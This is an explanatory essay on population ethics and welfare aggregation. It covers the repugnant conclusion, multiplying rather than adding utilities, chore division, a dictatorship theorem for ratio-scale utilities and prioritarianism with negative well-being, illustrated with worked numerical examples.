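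Showing that S is at least as good as T takes more work. A population of 201,000 people at 4 is at least as good as T, because its members are equally well off and its average is higher. The thousand excellent lives alone are at least as good as that population, so they are also at least as good as T. Suppose S were worse than T. Then S would also be worse than the excellent lives alone, so adding its 101 people at 4 would be bad. Adding 200,000 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad, so T would be no better than S, which contradicts the supposition.

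That makes P at least as good as T. But T has as many people as P, and everyone in T is better off, so T is better than P, which is a contradiction.

The total view avoids the problem by ranking T above S, which is the repugnant conclusion. The average view and a critical level of 5 avoid it by ranking R above Q, which is the sadistic conclusion. Maximin avoids it by ranking S above R, because it lets one slightly negative life outweigh any number of excellent ones.

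*Revisiting variable value population principles* cites a 2005 theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showing that, under a mild regularity condition, any principle that uses the sum rule for populations of the same size implies either the repugnant or the sadistic conclusion. So we can't avoid the choice by extending the sum in a different way.

The proof from 2000 assumes that we can rank every pair of populations, so one might escape it by leaving some pairs unranked. Arrhenius was doubtful, because if we can compare people's welfare and nothing else matters, it is unclear why an excellent population and a drab one should be incomparable. His 2011 theorem drops the assumption. It also replaces the condition ruling out the repugnant conclusion with one ruling out something closer to the very repugnant conclusion. Another condition requires only that, for some number of sufficiently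 bad lives, adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many. The total view fails the first of these two conditions, and critical-level views with α above zero fail the second.

These theorems show that a set of attractive demands is inconsistent, but not which demand to give up. The total view is consistent. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that every theory of population ethics is unsatisfactory, and traces the disagreement partly to the assumption that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering. The step from R to S relies on this assumption.

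The theorems may also matter less in practice. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, all the rival theories might favour the same policy.

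## Can multiplying utilities replace adding them?

Adding utilities requires an exchange rate between people's units, and every way of setting one is open to dispute. In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) keep Bentham's idea of utility as felt pleasure and pain but multiply people's utilities instead of adding them, which requires no exchange rate. This product rule is also called Nash social welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of gains to model bargaining in 1950.

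### A zero without a shared unit

The product rule needs a non-arbitrary zero, which von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities lack. Skyrms and Narens get one from time by measuring the utility of episodes, which are stretches of experience with a beginning and an end. An episode's utility is its intensity added up over its length, so an hour of pleasure at intensity 3 followed by half an hour at intensity 2 has a utility of 4. Pain has negative intensity.

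To build the scale, they first fix the length of the episodes at, say, an hour. An hour with two-thirds of the time at one intensity and one-third at another resembles a lottery with chances of two-thirds and one-third. If someone's ranking of such hours satisfies axioms like those for lotteries, it yields an interval scale. Then they let the length vary. If we join two episodes end to end, their utilities add, as the lengths of two rods do. An episode of no duration adds nothing, so it is worth zero. An intensity is zero if an hour of it is worth the same as no time at all. Only the unit remains arbitrary, so each person's pleasure has a ratio scale.

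On this account the order of experiences doesn't matter. Skyrms and Narens argue that this is compatible with liking dessert last, because serving dessert first changes how much pleasure each course gives, and the resulting pleasures still add up in any order. They admit that some of their axioms, such as the completeness of the ranking, are psychologically doubtful.

### Multiplying instead of adding

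The scale doesn't determine how Peter's unit compares with Paul's. Suppose option A gives Peter 5 and Paul 2, while option B gives Peter 4 and Paul 3. Both totals are 7, but A has the higher total if we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, and B does if we multiply Paul's by 100. Skyrms and Narens therefore call the sum meaningless.

The products are 10 for A and 12 for B, so B wins. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 makes the products 1,000 and 1,200, and B still wins. In general, multiplying Peter's numbers by c and Paul's by d multiplies both products by cd.

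The rule works because it compares proportional changes, which have no units. Moving from A to B cuts Peter's pleasure by 20% and raises Paul's by 50%. But proportions depend on where zero is. If we add 10 to both of Paul's numbers, A has the higher product, 60 to 52.

The rule still weighs Peter against Paul, because it treats a doubling for one as making up for a halving for the other. If we counted Peter's utility twice, changes of unit still wouldn't affect the ranking. But A would then score 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and B would score 4 × 4 × 3 = 48, so A would win instead of B. Equal weight for Peter and Paul therefore doesn't follow from measurement alone, and we have to add it as a moral demand.

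Some writers like the product rule because it seems to favour the worse-off, but Skyrms and Narens warn against reading it as a preference for equality. The rule ranks utilities of (5, 5) above (1, 20), by 25 to 20, although the second pair has the larger sum. If we multiply the first person's utilities by 20, the pairs become (100, 5) and (20, 20). The second pair now looks equal, but the rule still ranks it lower, by 400 to 500.

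When we add utilities, the division of money with the highest sum can depend heavily on the units we use for each person's utility. Suppose Peter and Paul have $100 to share, and each must get at least $1. Peter's utility equals the number of dollars he gets, and Paul's equals the square root of his. The sum is highest when Peter gets $99. If we multiply Paul's utilities by 100, it is highest when Paul gets $99. The product is highest when Peter gets two-thirds of the money in both cases.

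Nozick's utility monster can't arise under the product rule, since nobody can gain "more" than other people without a shared unit. This is an advantage only if there are no facts about whose pleasure is greater. As Browning and Veit point out, the case for the product rule weakens if we can find a principled way to set people's relative utilities. If biological evidence showed that one of Peter's points was worth a hundred of Paul's, the product rule would still rank outcomes the same way.

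### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule fits people's judgements better. They recruited adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept only those who passed a test of reading charts (646 of 3,239). Participants imagined that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit as follows:

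| Proposal | Saving for each group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Other scenarios concerned waiting days, travel time or years of life. In the main set, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagree in 162 of the 19,657 such scenarios, and Moore and colleagues drew 18 of those at random. Participants saw a bar chart whose area showed the sum, boxes whose volume showed the product, both charts, or neither, with 102 participants in each condition.

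With charts, between 67% and 76% of responses matched the product rule, and between 11% and 18% matched the sum rule. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. Random guessing would match each rule a third of the time. The chart that displayed the sum didn't persuade people to favour it. But people seem to have found the bare numbers hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it.

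I think the experiment gives good evidence that people dislike lopsided compromises, and weaker evidence that they favour the product in particular. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two moderate penalty settings, it agreed with the product rule in every scenario they analysed, so the responses fit both rules equally well. The researchers also don't think participants were multiplying in their heads.

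They also gave the scenarios to language models. In cases where the rules disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, chose the proposal with the highest product of utilities 83% to 93% of the time and never chose the one with the highest sum. Where the rules agreed, GPT-4 beat chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product.

The experiment did not test negative utilities. Moore and colleagues kept every utility at 1 or more because they regard the product as degenerate below that, so no proposal left any group worse off. The ranking by product also depends on measuring gains from the present situation. If each group in the table already had a utility of 100 and we added the savings to that, proposal two would have the larger product, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million.

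### Risk and new people

Even when everyone's utility is positive, the product rule runs into trouble with risk. Skyrms and Narens imagine options A, B and C that give Peter 1, 3 and 5, and Paul 5, 3 and 1. The products are 5, 9 and 5. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them an average of 3, the same as B. There are two ways to value the toss:

- If we multiply first and then average, the toss is worth 5 and B is worth 9. The rule prefers B, although Peter and Paul are both indifferent.
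- If we average first and then multiply, the toss is worth 9, although it is certain to produce an outcome worth 5. This violates the independence axiom.

Skyrms and Narens accept that anyone who keeps both the axiom and the Pareto principle ends up with Harsanyi's sum, which brings back the problem of units.

In their review of *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Bykvist and Gustafsson show that the rule can favor an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose Peter and Paul can either have a utility of 6 each for certain, or toss a coin for 9 each or 1 each. The toss gives each of them an average of only 5. But if we multiply their utilities before averaging, the toss is worth (81 + 1)/2 = 41 and the certain option is worth 36, so the rule ranks the toss higher.

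Averaging first avoids this result but fails when one choice leads to another. Suppose there are two gambles on the same coin:

| Gamble | Heads (Peter, Paul) | Tails (Peter, Paul) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Second | A further choice between (4, 6) and (10, 2) | 2, 10 |

If the further choice arises, the rule picks (4, 6) over (10, 2), since the product is 24 rather than 20. The second gamble therefore averages 3 for Peter and 8 for Paul, a product of 24. The first averages 5 for each, a product of 25, so the rule picks the first. But if they took the second gamble and then chose (10, 2), both would be better off by 1 than with the first gamble, however the coin landed.

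The product rule also can't compare populations of different sizes. A new person with a utility of 2 doubles the product, and one with a utility of 0.5 halves it, but these could be the same life measured in different units. Skyrms and Narens conclude that the repugnant conclusion is meaningless on their scale. Bykvist and Gustafsson answer that the opposite judgement then becomes meaningless too, so we can't say that a population with excellent lives is better than a much larger one with lives barely worth living.

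### When everyone is in pain

We can't simply multiply utilities if everyone is in pain. If two people have utilities of −2 and −3, the product is 6, and doubling both pains raises it to 24, as if things had improved. Adding a third sufferer at −1 to the original pair changes the product from 6 to −6, and adding a fourth makes it positive again.

Skyrms and Narens instead multiply the sizes of the pains and put a minus sign in front. Pains of 2 and 3 then score −6, and a change of units can't alter how two outcomes compare. But the apparent concern for the worse-off reverses. Pains of 1 and 20 score −20 and pains of 5 and 5 score −25, so the rule prefers to leave one person in severe pain. (The paper prints the first score as −10, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

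This again happens because the rule depends on proportional changes. Moving from (5, 5) to (1, 20) divides one person's pain by five and multiplies the other's by only four. The rule sets no limit on how bad the larger pain can get. Pains of 0.02 and 1,000 also score −20, so the rule would allow Paul's pain to rise from 5 to 1,000 if Peter's fell from 5 to 0.02.

### Dividing goods and chores

Economists who study fair division have met the same problem with household chores. With goods, a popular method is to give everyone the same amount of pretend money and look for prices at which people's favourite affordable bundles use up exactly what there is. In the result, called a competitive division, nobody envies anyone else's bundle, and no other division is better for someone without being worse for someone else. For a wide class of preferences, including all those where the utilities of separate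 items add up, this division also has the largest product of utilities, with zero set at getting nothing.

*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) extends this result to chores and to mixtures of goods and chores. In one of the paper's examples, with everyday chores filled in, cooking has a disutility of 1 for Peter and 2 for Paul, cleaning has a disutility of 3 for Peter and 1 for Paul, and shopping has a disutility of 1 for each.

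| Division | Peter's cost | Paul's cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul does everything | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Peter cooks, Paul cleans and shops | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peter cooks, Paul cleans, they split the shopping | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Peter cooks and shops, Paul cleans | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Peter cooks, shops and does a sixth of the cleaning | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| Peter cleans, Paul cooks and shops | 3 | 3 | 9 |

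Under Skyrms and Narens's score for pain, the best division of chores is the one with the smallest product, so one person would do everything. Choosing the largest product instead would divide the chores as badly as possible, and both people would prefer to split the shopping.

The competitive method still works if we replace prices with wages. Everyone has to earn the same amount and picks the least unpleasant way to do it. When Peter and Paul split the shopping, all three chores pay the same wage. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that the competitive divisions, the four middle rows of the table, are the critical points of the product among efficient divisions, including its local peaks and troughs. So chores can have several competitive outcomes where goods have only one, and with six people and five chores there can be 31. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest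 product, here the split shopping, but say that they have no specific moral argument for it. Used this way, the product only helps to choose among divisions that are already efficient, while a replacement for the sum rule would have to rank all outcomes.

We might try to turn chores into goods by dividing up exemptions from work. Doing every chore has a disutility of 5 for Peter and 4 for Paul. If we measure their gains from that baseline, the largest product is 3 × 3, and Peter does all the shopping. Changing the baseline has changed the division. Bogomolnaia and colleagues add that exemptions don't behave like ordinary goods, because nobody can use more than a full exemption from any chore.

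In another of their examples, reducing the work can hurt someone. One chore costs Peter 1 and Paul 4, a second costs Peter 4 and Paul 1, and each does the one he minds less. Then the first chore shrinks to a ninth of its size, so half of all the remaining work would cost Paul only 0.72. If we guarantee that nobody does worse than that equal share, Peter must take over at least 5/18 of Paul's chore, and Peter's cost rises from 1 to at least 1.11. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, for chores, no efficient rule with this guarantee and a single outcome can always prevent a reduction in work from hurting someone. For goods, the product rule ensures that having more to share never hurts anyone, as long as utilities add up across items.

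The contrast also appears when items can't be split. For goods whose values add up, maximising the product gives an efficient division in which any envy would disappear if we removed one item from the envied person's bundle. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (2025) addresses the matching question for chores, which had long been open, and notes that no similar technique is known for them. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) proves that such a division may not exist when costs don't simply add up because chores overlap. Its two-person example shows the same for goods whose values don't simply add up.

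Dissolving a business means dividing both assets and debts. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that a competitive division never leaves one person above zero and another below. If the assets outweigh the debts enough that everyone who could benefit can end up above zero, they all do, and the division maximises the product of their utilities. Otherwise everyone ends up below zero, or exactly at zero in borderline cases. This is possible because anyone above zero can take on more of the debts. Patients on a ward can't divide their pain this way, so some may be comfortable while others suffer.

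### Pleasure for some, pain for others

To handle such cases, Skyrms and Narens multiply the pleasures together, multiply the sizes of the pains together, and look for a way to combine the two results. Suppose that in scenario A Peter has a pleasure of 2 and Paul a pain of 1, while in scenario B Peter has a pleasure of 1 and Paul feels neither pleasure nor pain. Here are three possible formulas, with Paul's numbers in different units:

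| Paul's numbers | Pleasure − pain (A, B) | Pleasure / pain (A, B) | Pleasure / (1 + pain) (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1, 1: tie | 2, undefined | 1, 1: tie |
| Multiplied by 10 | −8, 1: B wins | 0.2, undefined | 0.18, 1: B wins |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 1.9, 1: A wins | 20, undefined | 1.82, 1: A wins |

Subtraction fails because its ranking depends on Paul's unit. Adding 1 to the pain prevents division by zero, but that 1 is an amount of pain in Paul's unit, so the third formula fails for the same reason.

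The quotient of pleasure and pain does better as long as nobody's utility changes sign. A pleasure of 4 with a pain of 1 gives a quotient of 4, which beats the quotient of 3 from a pleasure of 6 with a pain of 2, and changing the units never reverses that ranking. But suppose Peter has a pleasure of 10 and Paul's pain shrinks from 1 to 0.01. The quotient rises from 10 to 1,000, and it grows without limit as Paul's pain approaches zero. If Paul then becomes slightly happy, at 0.01, there is no pain left to divide by, and the group's pleasure is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The formula therefore ranks the group higher when Paul is slightly unhappy than when he is slightly happy.

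Skyrms and Narens found "no sensible meaningful way" to combine group pleasure and pain, and they restrict the rest of their paper to positive utilities. Bykvist and Gustafsson think this restriction severely limits where the theory applies and how much it can explain. They imagine a choice between a future of extremely happy people and a future of equally many extremely miserable people. The first plainly contains more well-being, but the product rule can't rank it higher if we count the whole history of each world, including people who have already suffered or flourished.

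Another formula probably won't fix this. A theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any ranking that allows both positive and negative utilities without comparing people's units must follow one person's preferences.

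## Why do negative utilities lead to a dictator?

Skyrms and Narens could not combine pleasures and pains in one formula without comparing people's units, and a theorem from 1997 explains why. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, asked which social rankings are possible when each person's utility has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit of its own. They imposed three conditions:

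- If everyone is better off in one list of utilities than in another, the first list ranks higher. This is the Pareto principle.
- The ranking is continuous. If one list is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to anyone's utility in either list.
- The ranking stays the same when we multiply each person's utilities by a positive number, which can differ from person to person.

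If all utilities are positive, the ranking must be a weighted product, such as Ann's utility times the square of Ben's. If utilities can also be negative, the ranking must follow one person, say Ann, so that one list is at least as good as another exactly when Ann's utility in it is at least as high.

This makes Ann a stronger dictator than the one in Arrow's theorem, who decides the ranking only when he strictly prefers one outcome. If Ann is equally well off whether Ben is in bliss or in agony, the two outcomes count as equally good. The strong Pareto principle forbids this, so no ranking is possible under it. Multiplying utilities violates the strong principle even if they can be zero but not negative. Any product with a zero in it is zero, so (0, 1) and (0, 100) tie, although the second is better for one person and worse for nobody.

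### The proof for two people

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) replaces a long and difficult proof with a much shorter one. The version below is for Ann and Ben, lists Ann's utility first, and uses numbers in place of some of the symbols.

Rescaling doesn't change (0, 0), so we start by comparing other lists to it. Suppose Ann is happy and Ben is suffering, as in (3, −2). If we divide Ann's numbers by 3 and multiply Ben's by 5, this list becomes (1, −10). With other multipliers, we can turn it into any list with the same signs. So the lists with those signs are all better than (0, 0), all worse, or all as good as it. They can't all be as good as (0, 0), because then they would be as good as one another, and both people are better off in (3, −2) than in (1, −10).

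Therefore, the pairs of utilities with a given combination of signs are either all better than (0, 0) or all worse. By the Pareto principle, pairs with two positive utilities are better and pairs with two negative utilities are worse. That leaves the two mixed combinations, in which one person's utility is positive and the other's is negative.

Suppose both mixed combinations are worse than (0, 0). Then (0, −1) is worse too, because both people are better off in (1, −0.5), which is itself worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) must also be worse than lists that are close enough to (0, 0). Let's say that (−0.1, 0) is close enough. By the same reasoning, (−0.1, 0) is worse than (0, 0), so it is also worse than some list even closer to (0, 0), say (0, −0.01). Writing < for "is worse than", we have

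(0, −1) < (−0.1, 0) < (0, −0.01)

Dividing Ben's numbers by 100 turns (0, −1) into (0, −0.01) and leaves (−0.1, 0) unchanged, because Ben's utility there is zero. The first comparison then implies that (0, −0.01) is worse than (−0.1, 0), which contradicts the second.

A mirror-image argument shows that the mixed combinations can't both be better than (0, 0), so one must be better and the other worse. Suppose the better one has Ann above zero and Ben below. Then any list with Ann above zero is better than (0, 0), however badly off Ben is, and any list with Ann below zero is worse. If Ann is at exactly zero, a tiny increase in her utility would make the list better than (0, 0) and a tiny decrease would make it worse, so by continuity the list is exactly as good as (0, 0).

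We still need to show that Ann also decides comparisons between other lists. By the Pareto principle and continuity, (2, 0) is at least as good as (1, 0). If they were equally good, we could keep halving Ann's numbers, and (2, 0) would be exactly as good as (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0) and so on. These lists approach (0, 0), so (2, 0) would be exactly as good as (0, 0), which we have ruled out. Therefore (2, 0) is better than (1, 0).

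By continuity, (2, −0.001) is also better than (1, 0), if 0.001 is small enough. Multiplying Ben's numbers by a million then shows that (2, −1,000) is better than (1, 0). The same argument works however small Ann's advantage is, and the ranking reverses if she is worse off. So (1.01, −1,000) is better than (1, 0) and (0.99, −1,000) is worse, and by continuity (1, −1,000) is exactly as good as (1, 0), which means that Ben's utility makes no difference.

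### Leaving out pain, or allowing jumps

We can avoid the dictator by using the product rule only when everyone's utility is above zero. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, calls this restriction "rather innocuous", because people's utilities can still differ in many ways. That seems right if zero means getting nothing when goods are divided. But if zero means a neutral feeling, the restriction excludes everyone in pain. Adding a constant to make every utility positive doesn't solve this, because the product depends on where zero is.

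We could instead give up continuity. Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, describes a ranking that looks at the signs of Ann's and Ben's utilities first, from best to worst:

(+, +), (+, 0), (0, +), (0, 0), (−, +), (+, −), (0, −), (−, 0), (−, −)

If two lists have the same signs, the ranking multiplies the pleasures and divides by the sizes of the pains. These are the products and quotients that Skyrms and Narens considered. Their quotient failed when someone's pain turned into pleasure, but this ranking uses the order of the signs to settle those cases. It has no dictator, satisfies even the strong Pareto principle, and doesn't depend on anyone's unit.

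It still has strange results. It ranks (−1,000, 0) above (−0.001, −0.001), although Ann's pain is a million times as bad in the first list, and it would do so however slight Ben's pain was in the second. It also treats Ann and Ben differently. It ranks (1, 0) above (0, 1), and if one of them has to suffer while the other is happy, it always ranks the outcome where Ann suffers higher.

Nebel proves that some favouritism of this kind is unavoidable. To treat people alike, a rule must give the same social ranking if Ann and Ben swap preferences, which doesn't require comparing their units. When only utilities matter, this means that swapping the two numbers in a list leaves it equally good. But then we can derive a contradiction without using continuity:

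1. (2, −1) is as good as (−1, 2), which is better for both people than (−2, 1). So (2, −1) is better than (−2, 1).
2. If we halve Ann's numbers and double Ben's, this becomes: (1, −2) is better than (−1, 2).
3. But (1, −2) is as good as (−2, 1), which is worse for both people than (−1, 2). So (1, −2) is worse than (−1, 2).

This version works for any even number of people. For odd numbers, Nebel uses the strong Pareto principle and lists in which everyone except one person is at zero.

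Nebel doesn't think continuity is obviously required. Its usual defence is that a small error in measuring utility shouldn't change the ranking. He replies that we may need to know people's utilities exactly to know which outcome is better, and that a jump at zero isn't unreasonable when zero has a special meaning. This is a fair defence of jumps, but a utilitarian who gives up continuity to escape the dictator still can't treat Ann and Ben alike.

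### Comparing units

The proof of dictatorship divided Ben's numbers by 100 and left Ann's alone. If we know how their units compare, we have to rescale both people's numbers by the same factor. Dividing both people's numbers by 100 turns (−0.1, 0) into (−0.001, 0), and the contradiction disappears. With this restriction, the sum rule meets the three conditions, but so does maximin, so we need further assumptions to get the sum.

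In a 2024 paper, Nebel looks for them in extensive measurement, the method of joining things end to end that Skyrms and Narens used for episodes of pleasure and pain. His framework also covers other things that can be joined, such as periods of a society's history. He assumes that a person's utility in two joined periods is the sum of that person's utilities in each.

He also replaces Arrow's independence condition with a weaker one, which lets the social ranking of x and y depend on how people rank combinations made from copies of x and y. If Ann thinks three copies of x in a row are exactly as good as two copies of y, then x is worth two-thirds as much to her as y. Arrow's condition excludes this information.

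The last assumption is that the social ranking can be measured in the same way as individual utility. One consequence is that if future a is better than future b, a is still better when the same past comes before both.

Without comparisons between people, these assumptions and the Pareto principle again imply a dictator, even though they don't include continuity for lists of utilities. Nebel first shows that the social ranking must be based on a weighted sum of utilities. If Ann's and Ben's weights are both 1, then (2, −1) has a total of 1 and is better than (0, 0). But if we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, the total becomes −8 and the list is worse than (0, 0). The ranking stays the same under every such change of units only if one person has all the weight.

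With full comparisons between people, the result is very different. Nebel now allows the population to vary, and assumes that adding a period in which a person doesn't exist leaves their life unaffected. He also requires equal treatment within any fixed population. The only rule that meets all his conditions is classical utilitarianism, the total view.

We can state this rule without numbers. Outcome x is better than outcome y if living the lives of everyone in x one after another, as a single very long life, is better than doing the same for y. A life is neutral if joining it to another life makes the other life neither better nor worse, so we don't have to choose a zero separately.

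Nebel points out that no standard derivation of classical utilitarianism had distinguished it from versions such as the average view. His derivation relies heavily on the assumption about social rankings. Suppose Ann suffered in the past while Ben thrived, and we are choosing between a future that favours Ann and one that favours Ben. Someone who cares about equality over whole lives might favour Ann to make up for her past. The assumption rules this out because it implies that which future is better doesn't depend on the past. Nebel regards it as an open question whether we can measure well-being or social value in this way.

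### A new unit or a new amount of pain?

The remaining way out is to reject the condition about rescaling. Sen noticed in 1977 that doubling everyone's numbers can mean either that everyone is twice as well off or that we have started using a unit half the size. The condition sounds harmless if we think only of the change of unit, because nothing should depend on whether we measure Ben's pain in large units or small ones.

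Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that the standard framework confuses the two. They imagine a society that normally prefers the higher total but gives priority to the worst-off person when anybody falls below some threshold. Let's put the threshold at 30 of the original units:

| Situation | x (Ann, Ben) | y (Ann, Ben) | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
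| Original well-being, original unit | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | x, with the higher total |
| Well-being halved, original unit | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | y, with the better-off worst-off person |
| Well-being halved, unit halved | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | y, for the same reason |

Nothing changes for Ann and Ben between the second row and the third, so society should still prefer y. The threshold is now 60 of the smaller units, and Ann is still below it in both outcomes. But the numbers are the same as in the first row, and in the standard framework the same numbers must give the same ranking. Society's policy is coherent, but it is impossible within this framework. Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to specify the scale along with the numbers. The ranking must then stay the same when only the scale changes, but it can change when people's lives get better or worse.

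The same confusion affects the proof of dictatorship. If turning (3, −2) into (1, −10) only changes the units, Ben's pain is the same before and after. But the proof also uses the Pareto principle to rank (3, −2) above (1, −10) because both people are better off in it, and in that comparison Ben's pain is five times as bad in (1, −10). The rescaling condition therefore implies that making Ben's actual pain worse by any factor can never affect whether the outcome is better than (0, 0). This is a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the fact that units are arbitrary.

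Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, makes this explicit by replacing utilities with the amounts of well-being they stand for. His rankings can then refer to particular amounts. One of them sets a threshold for each person, ranks outcomes by how many people are above their thresholds, and breaks ties using a fixed order of people. This ranking isn't a dictatorship, and it needs only each person's own ordering. Nebel denies that it compares Ann's well-being with Ben's. We can say that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is lighter than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight.

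We can also construct Nebel's weighted sum, whose weights have units like prices, by choosing one improvement for Ann and one for Ben. We express each person's gains and losses as multiples of that person's improvement, then add up the multiples. The sum changes smoothly as people's utilities pass through zero, and both people's utilities affect it.

The best argument for the rescaling condition, according to Nebel, is that we could never detect the changes it requires us to ignore, such as Jevons's thousandfold difference in sensitivity. If the correct ranking depended on such a difference, we might never know the correct ranking. Nebel answers that some moral facts may be unknowable, and that the Pareto principle would still settle many comparisons. We might also be confident that one outcome is better than another before we have measured anyone's well-being, and use such judgements to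 work out the right scale. He accepts that simpler theories are preferable, other things being equal, and that some violations of the condition are absurd, like ranking objects by their weight in grams plus their height in inches.

These replies show that the theorem doesn't require a dictator, but they also weaken the case for the product rule. Skyrms and Narens rejected the sum because its ranking changes with people's units. If we can fix the weights by referring to particular amounts of well-being, the sum no longer has that problem, and we have much less reason to multiply.

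### Does escaping Arrow require comparing welfare?

Arrow and Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that we need interpersonal comparisons. Later theorists disagreed, because the Borda count and range normalisation avoid a dictator without assuming anything about how people's scales compare. Both methods give up independence, since their ranking of two options depends on what else is on the list. Many concluded that we can avoid a dictator either by comparing people's welfare or by letting the other options affect the ranking.

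Baccelli argues that letting the other options matter is a way of comparing people. Suppose an option is 60% of the way from Ann's worst option to her best, and 40% of the way from Ben's worst to his best. These percentages stay the same whatever units and zeros we choose, so we can compare them. The Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Baccelli doesn't consider this a comparison of welfare, but it does compare other information about people.

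The product rule for positive utilities keeps both independence and separate scales, whereas rules usually have to give up one of them. It can keep both because it compares people's proportional gains and losses. Baccelli concludes that any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator must compare people's welfare or some other information about them.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had suggested that a claim this weak "may not be very profound", since even picking a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli replies that picking a dictator only compares people's names, and that the weaker claim keeps what was right in Arrow's view. With the weaker claim, we at least know what to look for in any rule that is said to avoid comparisons.

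If Ann's utility falls from 2 to −1, the ratio of new to old is −0.5 in every unit, so we could compare it with a ratio for Ben. But when utilities can be negative, Weymark and Tsui's theorem implies that no continuous ranking of lists of utilities can use such ratios to take both people's utilities into account. Range normalisation can handle negative utilities because it measures from each person's worst option rather than from zero. It treats Ann and Ben alike, but it brings back the problem of agony and annoyance.

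## Can extra weight for the worst-off extend below zero?

Suppose we have solved the problem of units and know where zero is, so we can say that Ann's pain of −4 is twice as bad as Ben's pain of −2. Nebel (2024) considers this kind of scale, a ratio scale shared between people, the strongest that anyone could plausibly use to measure welfare. Even with such a scale, the sum rule counts a one-point gain equally whether it goes to someone in agony or someone in bliss. Prioritarians want it to count for more when it goes to the person in agony.

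### Priority above zero

Derek Parfit drew philosophers' attention to this view in a 1991 lecture. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, quote his statement of it: "Benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit compared being badly off to being at a high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe even if nobody lives further down. Likewise, the extra weight depends on a person's own level of well-being, not on how far they are below other people.

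The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by

g(w_1) + g(w_2) + … + g(w_n)

where w_i is person i's lifetime well-being and g is a strictly increasing, strictly concave function. "Increasing" means that every gain raises the score, and "concave" means that each further point raises it by less. Taking a point from a better-off person and giving it to a worse-off one is therefore an improvement, as long as the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

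Most applied work uses a function named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−k) / (1−k), or log w when k = 1

The positive number k sets the strength of the priority. A small gain counts 2^k times as much for someone half as well off. Parfit's example, taken from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is about a parent with one healthy child and one sick child. The parent can move to a city with good treatment for the sick child or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child's utility would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the sick child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb.

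| k | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum rule) | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| 1/2 | 15.27 | 16.00 | Suburb |
| 1 | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| 2 | −0.150 | −0.151 | City |

(When k = 1, the total is the logarithm of the product, so the ranking is the same as the product rule's.)

The legal scholar Matthew Adler favours the Atkinson form because its ranking doesn't depend on the unit used to measure well-being. Multiplying everyone's well-being by c multiplies every term by c^(1−k), or adds log c to every term when k = 1. According to Nebel, no other prioritarian rule has this property when the population is fixed.

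### What happens below zero

Negative numbers have no real logarithms or square roots, so for many values of k, one person with negative well-being makes the whole total undefined. Other values give defined but perverse results. When k = 3, the function is −1/(2w²), so making a pain ten times worse, from −1 to −10, counts as an improvement because the score rises from −0.5 to −0.005.

We could extend the square root to negative utilities by taking the root of the size of the pain and putting a minus sign in front. Then (−1, −9) scores −1 − 3 = −4, while (−5, −5) scores about −4.47. The rule ranks the unequal misery higher, just as the product of pains did. Each extra point of pain adds less to the root, so the rule gives less weight to further suffering the worse off someone already is.

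Adler could restrict the rule to choices in which everyone's life is worth living. Nebel replies that there are no such choices, because we can never be certain that nobody in a whole society has a life below zero or would have one under some policy. Even a small probability of such a life makes the expected score undefined or perverse. We would need another rule for all real choices, and might as well use it everywhere.

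### Why the curve has to be straight

No better patch exists if the ranking must stay independent of the unit. Suppose that raising Ann from 0 to 1 while lowering Ben from 0 to −0.5 leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. We can then double all these numbers without changing the ranking, so Ann's rise from 0 to 2 must exactly make up for Ben's fall from 0 to −1. Ann's second point therefore counts for as much as Ben's second half-point.

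A prioritarian thinks Ann's second point counts for less than her first, because she is better off by then. But then Ben's second half-point of loss also counts for less than his first, although he is worse off by then. To avoid giving less weight to deeper misery, a prioritarian would have to count all points above zero equally, and all points below zero equally. Nebel derives the contradiction directly from the Pigou-Dalton principle and the other prioritarian conditions, using four people.

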